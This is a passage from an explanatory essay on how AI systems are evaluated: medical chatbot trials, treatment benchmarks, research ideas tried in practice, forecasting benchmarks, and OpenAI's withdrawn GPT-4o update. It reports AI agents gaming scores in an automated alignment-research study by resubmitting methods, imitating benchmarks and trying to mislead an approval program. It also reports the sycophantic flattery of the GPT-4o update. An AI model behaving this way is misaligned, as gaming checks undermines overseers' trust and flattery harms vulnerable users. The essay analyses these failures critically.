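Participants were imagining an illness. Someone really in pain might describe it more fully or pay closer attention to the advice, but fear could also make them do worse. The study measured decisions about written scenarios, not health outcomes, so it is closer to real use than an exam but less direct than Penda's trial.

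### Newer models and newer trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would get better results. A model that always asked how a headache began would avoid one of the failures they saw.

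Later tests suggest that newer products still have the problem. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The study used written cases without real users, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose such cases affects the failure rate. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) also criticizes benchmarks, for starting from a well-described case. It tested newer models with misspelled, incomplete messages that revealed the danger only gradually. But it used four scripted conversations, and scripts have some of the same weaknesses as simulated patients.

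Researchers have also begun randomized trials of chatbots designed for one part of a patient's care. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested one for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested one that community members helped design. In Bean and colleagues' study, by contrast, people received a general-purpose model and had to work out for themselves what to tell it.

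Some trials of other medical tools have found benefits. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which a model drafted notes for clinicians to check, and the notes improved on every measure of quality. Kaul and Khurshid cite a randomized trial of software that writes notes from a conversation as evidence that such tools reduce clinicians' paperwork and burnout. Less burnout is itself an outcome, though a separate one from patients' health. Because the software is meant to save clinicians work, this trial measured whether it served its purpose.

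### What the count of 16 benchmarks covers

Kaul and Khurshid estimate how rarely medical AI research uses patients' outcomes. They started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found only 16 reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real outcomes. That is 0.3% of the total, but most of the studies could not have qualified because they were about diagnosis, exam questions or other tasks.

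The review had labeled 789 of the studies as concerning treatment. Kaul and Khurshid had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify these from their titles and abstracts, then checked its classifications by hand. They counted a study as a reusable benchmark if it had standard cases with fixed answers, so that other researchers could run it automatically on a new model. This left 180 that were both reusable and really about treatment:

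| Source of the correct answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 98 |
| Human opinion | 58 |
| Outcomes in patients' records | 16 |
| Outcomes in randomized trials | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 8 |

The fairer figure is therefore 16 of 180, or 9%. Across all 789 studies, including those that other researchers could not reuse, 51 used real outcomes. Both counts could be somewhat too low, because an abstract may not mention where the correct answers came from. They still support the main claim, since the answers in 87% of the reusable benchmarks came from guidelines and opinions.

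Guidelines can be wrong for a particular patient, even though they summarize a great deal of evidence. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and she was taking another, furosemide, to treat it. Her physicians stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and both her heart condition and the swelling improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, cited the guidelines and recommended more furosemide. A grader working from the same guidelines might well have approved that recommendation. This single published case shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are.

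The 16 benchmarks compare a model's answers with what happened to past patients, whereas Penda's trial measured what happened when clinicians used a model. The trial would not count as a reusable benchmark because nobody can rerun it automatically on a new model.

Past records also show only what happened under the treatment a patient received. If doctors give the better of two drugs to their sickest patients, more patients will die on that drug than on the other, and a benchmark based on raw death rates would penalize a model for recommending it. Randomized trials avoid this problem, and Kaul and Khurshid propose testing whether models can predict trial results. Developers would have to use trials whose results were not in the models' training data. Such a test could show that a model can identify which treatments work, but not that clinicians would take its advice. Penda's officers fully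 followed the advice they were given for only a fifth of the red alerts.

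## Research ideas before and after they are tried

Experts can rate a research idea before anyone knows whether it works, much as Penda's reviewers rated treatment plans without following the patients. Once the idea has been tried, they can also consider the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by people or by a language model. Reviewers who had only read the ideas preferred the model's, but that preference disappeared among reviewers who saw the results.

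### Scores before and after the work

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same three researchers. In that study, 49 experts on language technology wrote ideas for new ways to prompt language models, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same seven topics, including coding and social bias. Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the agent's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts' ideas.

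In the second study, participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from one of those topics. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. Each project had four or five reviewers.

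| Measure (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 1.35 |

Before the ideas were tried, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but none of those final differences is significant. The study is therefore good evidence that readers overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

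A second analysis makes the human lead look firmer than it is. Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point and found human ideas significantly ahead on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, because if a method fails in its experiments, all of its reviewers see that failure. The number of projects therefore matters more than the number of reviews.

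Different people scored the ideas before and after the work. A stricter second group would have given lower scores to both the AI and the human ideas, but the human ideas' scores hardly changed on three of the four measures. Reviewers also rated the two sets of projects about equally for code quality and for how closely they followed the original idea. Dropouts are a bigger concern, because 23 of the 66 recruits did not finish. If people tended to abandon bad ideas, the finished projects would no longer be a random sample. However, all but one of the dropouts left for personal reasons, and the other had an idea that was too vague to carry out.

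### What readers had missed

Reviewers of a written idea had to guess whether it would work, and many assumed it would. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, nearly all reviewers took the results into account. One gave a low score to a method for more empathetic replies because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

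Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed faults that were already visible in the proposals, such as heavy computing requirements or a lack of comparisons with existing methods. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked them.

Some AI ideas were less practical than they looked. One impressed its first reviewers with a plan to have native speakers judge whether a model's replies suited their culture. The participant who carried it out used a model grader instead, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the replies had really improved. Participants similarly dropped human raters from five other AI ideas, but not from any of the human ideas. Leaving out all six AI ideas does not change the study's conclusions.

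The final scores are still opinions. Reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each project, and nobody measured whether other researchers later used the methods. But these reviewers could see whether a method had outperformed competing methods, which the first group had to predict.

Scores from before and after the ideas were tried were weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that most excited reviewers at first tended to score lower once tried. With 24 AI ideas and a few reviewers for each, chance could explain much of this pattern. The ideas covered only prompting techniques, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Newer models may produce ideas that do better when tried.

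### Having a program try the ideas

A hundred hours of expert work per idea is too much for most purposes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries ideas automatically. A language model proposes an idea, and the same model or another one turns it into code. The system then runs the experiment and returns the score to the model that proposed the idea.

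They used two tasks: improving the reinforcement learning that trains a small model to solve math problems, and shortening the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in predicting text. In each round, the system tried 50 or 80 ideas. Some were variations on earlier ideas that had beaten the starting code, and the rest had to be new. The share of variations grew over ten rounds.

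| | Accuracy on math problems | Training time for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human entries came from a class of Stanford students for the math task and a public competition for the training task. The search's lead over the best student is too small to mean much, because 69.4% is the top score among hundreds of ideas, all chosen and scored on the same problems. The gains over the starting code are much too large to explain this way. On the training task, the system nearly halved the time, but the best human entry was still more than nine times as fast as the system's.

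By learning from results, the search found better ideas than GPT-5 proposed without feedback in the same number of attempts. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over many rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early.

Si and colleagues also used the experimental scores as rewards to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because it learned to repeat a few simple changes that were easy to program. Suppose a model proposes ten ideas, of which nine achieve nothing and one raises accuracy by 20 points. The average gain is 2 points. If the model learns to propose the same safe change ten times, for 3 points each, the average rises to 3 points but the 20-point idea is lost. A researcher needs only one excellent idea, so rewarding the average idea can train a model for the wrong goal even when every score is accurate.

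Cheating can inflate measured scores too. In early versions of the training task, several proposed changes let the small model see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to rewrite the test to prevent this.

### AI agents that work on measurable safety failures

AI safety researchers can use similar methods when a failure is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

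Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to the small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

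If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if even one score doesn't improve. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0, although the ordinary average would be 33%.

To check for over-optimization, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

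The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The evidence better supports their more modest conclusion that agents can supply far more promising methods than people can.

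Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In the others, it imitated the benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the program that approved its methods. None of the methods chosen for the main results involved detected cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so the true number could be higher if the model tends to overlook its own cheating.

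Many of the measurements also depend on language models, which grade some of the benchmarks and run Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behavior in conversation. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. But the agent had spent about 60 hours optimizing for Petri scores, so the audit may overstate how safe the new version is. The study did not measure how the models behaved with real users.

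Many safety questions have no benchmark, so someone has to judge the research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look compelling and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers might then wrongly believe that they had made a system safe.

### Choosing between untested safety proposals

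*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two proposals were compared in the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least 2 points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. Scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair agreed with this label 77% of the time.

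People agreed much less before this filtering. Their first judgments of proposals matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and after discussion agreement across all judgments was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, and requiring a 2-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore applies only to unusually clear choices between proposals.

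The models' scores are also uncertain. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range, and the other 18 models are within it. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be a roughly 40% to 50% chance that at least one would reach about 60%. Fable 5's score is somewhat more convincing than this suggests, because it rose from 48% to 60% when the model had more time to reason, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

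Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, a gain of only about three pairs.

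### Are expert labels the right standard?

Expert labels are the right standard for a model meant to stand in for a researcher's feedback, which is the use Baig and colleagues have in mind. But the labels may not show which proposal would lead to better research. The 77% figure compares researchers with one another, so it measures the labels' reliability. Their validity is unknown because nobody has carried out the proposals.

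The results from the prompting ideas give reason to doubt the TASTE researchers' judgments. The experts who scored those ideas also worked from written descriptions, and their scores predicted the later reviews poorly. The gap between scores and reviews was largest for ideas written by a model, and a model wrote every proposal in TASTE. The TASTE researchers could correct one another, but they took only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

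Experiments could settle some of the researchers' disagreements about proposals. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Trying the proposal could often show who was right. In another 17%, one of them had misread the text, which more careful reading would fix. But in 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. No experiment can settle that, and a proposal that fails may still have been the better one to try.

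Testing the labels would also be expensive. The proposals in TASTE were modeled on human proposals for four-month projects, each with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 of computing a month. If the benchmark's 50 proposals are similar in size, carrying them all out would take 200 to 400 researcher-months and up to $3 million of computing. Carrying out a small random sample would cost less and could still show whether the labels are badly wrong. For proposals about risks from future AI systems, even a finished project may not show whether the research would prevent the harm.

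Until someone runs such a test, a high score on TASTE would show only that a model shares the preferences of ten researchers. Such a model could save those researchers time, but its score would not justify letting it decide alone which safety research to fund.

### Anthropic's estimate of research led by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is for August, when Claude worked under human supervision, and is up from less than 1% in February. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude models helped measure their own share of the work.

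Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of AI-led work as one of three measurements for the public, along with the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to internal data and have them monitor such figures.

If the grader always slightly overstated Claude's role, the 26% would be too high, but that alone could not explain a rise from below 1%. A change of grader could explain part of the rise, since another version of a model may classify the same work differently as leading or assisting. The outside evaluators could check for this by having one version of the grader rate work from both months. They could also have Anthropic's researchers rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. Neither check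 would show whether the work Claude led was any good, because the estimate measures only who led the research.

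## Forecasts scored by what happens

A forecast is easier to check than the untried safety proposals in TASTE. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by the end of June, anyone can look up in July whether it passed, and no grader has to judge the forecast. But telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes time and a lot of questions.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

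(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If they think the probability is *p* and report *f*, their expected score is

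*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (*f* − *p*)² is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 90% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Exaggerated confidence may impress a reader, but it worsens the expected Brier score.

The last term also makes it hard to compare scores on different sets of questions. The best expected score on coin tosses is 0.25, but a forecaster who knows only that certain events happen 5% of the time can expect 0.0475 by answering 5% to every question about them.

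### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark made up only of questions about future events, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Each night, a program collects two kinds of questions. Market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or predict them. Dataset questions, such as whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now, come from templates that the program fills in with public data.

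The benchmark releases a new set of questions every two weeks. It fixes each set ten days before the forecasts are due and records a "freeze value" for each question, such as the current market price. Human forecasters need those ten days, but AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which makes the test harder to game.

A dataset question asks for forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and the program checks the data as each date arrives. A market question resolves when the site declares an answer. In the 2024 design, the benchmark provisionally scored unresolved market questions against the site's latest crowd forecast, using agreement with the crowd as a surrogate for the outcome.

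For comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups answered 200 questions, and each group's median forecast counted as its answer. The superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122.

### Where the best systems stand in 2026

In July 2026, several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi's system with that of the superforecasters found no significant difference (p = 0.41), though this doesn't prove they are equally accurate.

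The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions. On market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated these figures in August. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's difference was −0.0220 on its own questions. Cassi therefore leads by 0.0047, but the published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

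Dominus also shows how much the entries owe to human forecasts. These scores for market questions are on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied without changes | 70.9 |
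| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This comparison slightly favors the market, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the question set.

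Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a single round from 2024 poorly represents superforecasters, who normally work in teams and update their forecasts. It also points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. The 2024 participants did see one another's forecasts and discuss them during the second half of their nine days. They also had the market prices. But the age of the human data is a weakness, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

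Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus provide newer human data. Ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best AI bots, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question on the site's scale. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding weaker forecasters did not help. On both ForecastBench and Metaculus, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert forecasters.

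### How many questions a comparison needs

Small differences in skill take many resolved questions to detect. Suppose two forecasters' Brier scores truly differ by 0.01 on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√*n*. For the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, *n* must be

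(1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

Even then, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time. Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about 1,770 questions. A model grader could score that many answers in an afternoon, but forecasts can't be scored until the events happen. Developers can try to shorten the wait by combining a few outcomes with many model grades.

Questions about related events provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. If a forecaster is too optimistic about a share price next week, the same mistake probably affects the forecast for next month. Suppose forecasts come in groups of eight, and the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. By the formula for panels of graders, each group counts as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent questions. The comparison would then need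 about 3,900 forecasts instead of 860.

Questions that depend on the same event can also put a gambler at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 500 other events has a two-thirds chance of happening if one party wins and a one-third chance if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first party will win answers 67% every time, and can expect to score 0.22 if that party wins and 0.33 if it loses. That is worse on average, but it beats the honest forecaster half the time. Adding more questions that depend on the same election would not fix this, but a second test period with a different election would help.

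### Testing on events that have already happened

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events while trying to withhold anything published later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak.

A model may have learned about events after its stated training cutoff. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than the official date, it gave the exact date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in that extra month. It might have guessed, because the press had already discussed the visit. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model can also learn the outcome from later texts, even if the question never appears in its training data.

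Search engines can also leak information from after a cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from before October 2024 and found one, supposedly from January, that mentioned the winner of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. Even correctly dated results can give hints. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine's ranking reflects what people looked for during the pandemic. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports substantial leakage from ordinary prompting and from unfiltered search.

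The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 could include that question only if it had already resolved, and because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, the answer had to be no. In one widely used dataset, at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early in this way, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

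Questions that researchers write from old news articles have a different bias, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask this beforehand, so the question's existence suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 model on questions from one such dataset without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

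A good backtest score could come from leaks and shortcuts instead of skill, and it is difficult to tell how much of it does. Paleka and colleagues don't prove that these problems inflated any particular claim about AI forecasters.

### Disputes over what happened

Someone still has to decide whether an event matches the wording of a question. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, where people bet real money, has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially. They also cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool determined the answers.

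Such errors weaken the incentive for honesty. Suppose 5% of outcomes, chosen at random, are recorded backwards. A forecaster who is rightly certain that an event will happen expects a Brier score of 0.05 from reporting 100%, but a better (lower) score of 0.0475 from reporting 95%. Forecasters then score best by predicting what the records will show, including the mistakes.

### Checking whether forecasts cohere

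Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known. If a model gives Democrats and Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, at least one forecast is too high. For each party, someone could sell the model a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if that party wins, collecting $1.20 in total and paying out at most $1. Forecasts are coherent when nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against them.

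In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten checks of this kind. One tests whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. Models that deviated more from this rule also tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the rule that links the probability of "A or B" to the separate probabilities of A and B, the correlations were only 0.14 and −0.24. The study covered few models, and the link may partly exist because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also reports that more coherent models tend to be more accurate.

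But a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and badly wrong. Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 10%, and two forecasters each give a probability for rain and another for no rain:

| Forecaster | Rain | No rain | Sum | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0.73 |
| Incoherent | 20% | 90% | 110% | 0.095 |

The coherent forecaster passes the coherence check but does far worse than someone who always answers 50%, while the other forecaster fails it despite being nearly right about the weather. The check compares a model's answers only with one another, so it can prove that some forecast is wrong but not that any forecast is right.

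Making forecasts consistent may therefore improve their accuracy only a little. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first. Moving both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now wrong. Across ForecastBench questions, making the smallest changes that removed all contradictions improved Brier scores by 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every contradiction when it revised the forecasts, but the scores got 4% worse.

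### Training on resolved questions

Outcomes can also provide the reward in training. Unlike a majority-vote reward, an outcome does not depend on the model's own answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model was the negative of its Brier score, so a forecast of 80% received a reward of −0.04 if the event happened and −0.64 if it did not. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from early work of this kind at 5% to 10%.

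Yuan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. Its input was the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, and training penalized it for inaccuracy, for contradictions and for straying far from the original forecasts. On 1,587 later questions, the average Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and contradictions shrank by more than 80%. Averaging ten separate forecasts from GPT-5.1 improved the score by 6.6% without any training. When the small model was given the forecasts without the reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%.

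Training can also change how a model looks for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions while letting it search the web. Its calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities matched how often events happened, improved by 30% to 40%, and its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. With so few questions, that gap is no evidence that the Qwen model forecasts better, but matching a much more expensive model is a gain.

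Outcomes are noisy rewards because even a well-judged forecast of 80% receives −0.64 a fifth of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened. Models trained for too long may also drift toward forecasts near 0% or 100%. A model that has memorized the outcomes of its training questions can improve its reward by answering them with certainty, although the Brier score does not reward this drift on new questions.

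Leaks can corrupt training as well as testing. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasts earn the highest expected reward, but the proof assumes that no outcome leaks. If pages with the answers get through the search filter, training rewards the model for finding them. Training questions can also reveal one another's answers, since a model that has learned who won an election can infer that the winner also won their party's primary. To keep such leaks out of their results, Yuan and colleagues trained only on questions that had resolved before March 2026 and tested on questions released from May 10 onward.

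## The ChatGPT update that tested well and was withdrawn

Most chatbot conversations never resolve the way a forecasting question does. If someone asks ChatGPT how to handle a quarrel with her sister, OpenAI doesn't find out how the quarrel ended, but it can see whether she clicked thumbs-up. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was trained partly on such clicks and had done well in a trial with real users. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

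### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

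An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and clicks for the rest, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the clicks caused.

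### Why the release went ahead

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that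 the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

OpenAI had to choose between acting on the testers' unease and relying on the favorable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences and usage, and training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks. A model trained to earn more of them should get more in a trial, even if its advice hasn't improved. The test probably measured users' approval accurately, but OpenAI treated that approval as evidence that the model was better for users.

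### The withdrawal and what followed

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after users complained, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints were opinions too, and they came from the most vocal of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, so they don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user. Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem either, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three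 died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't account for cases spread over months. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavior problems, such as problems with deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

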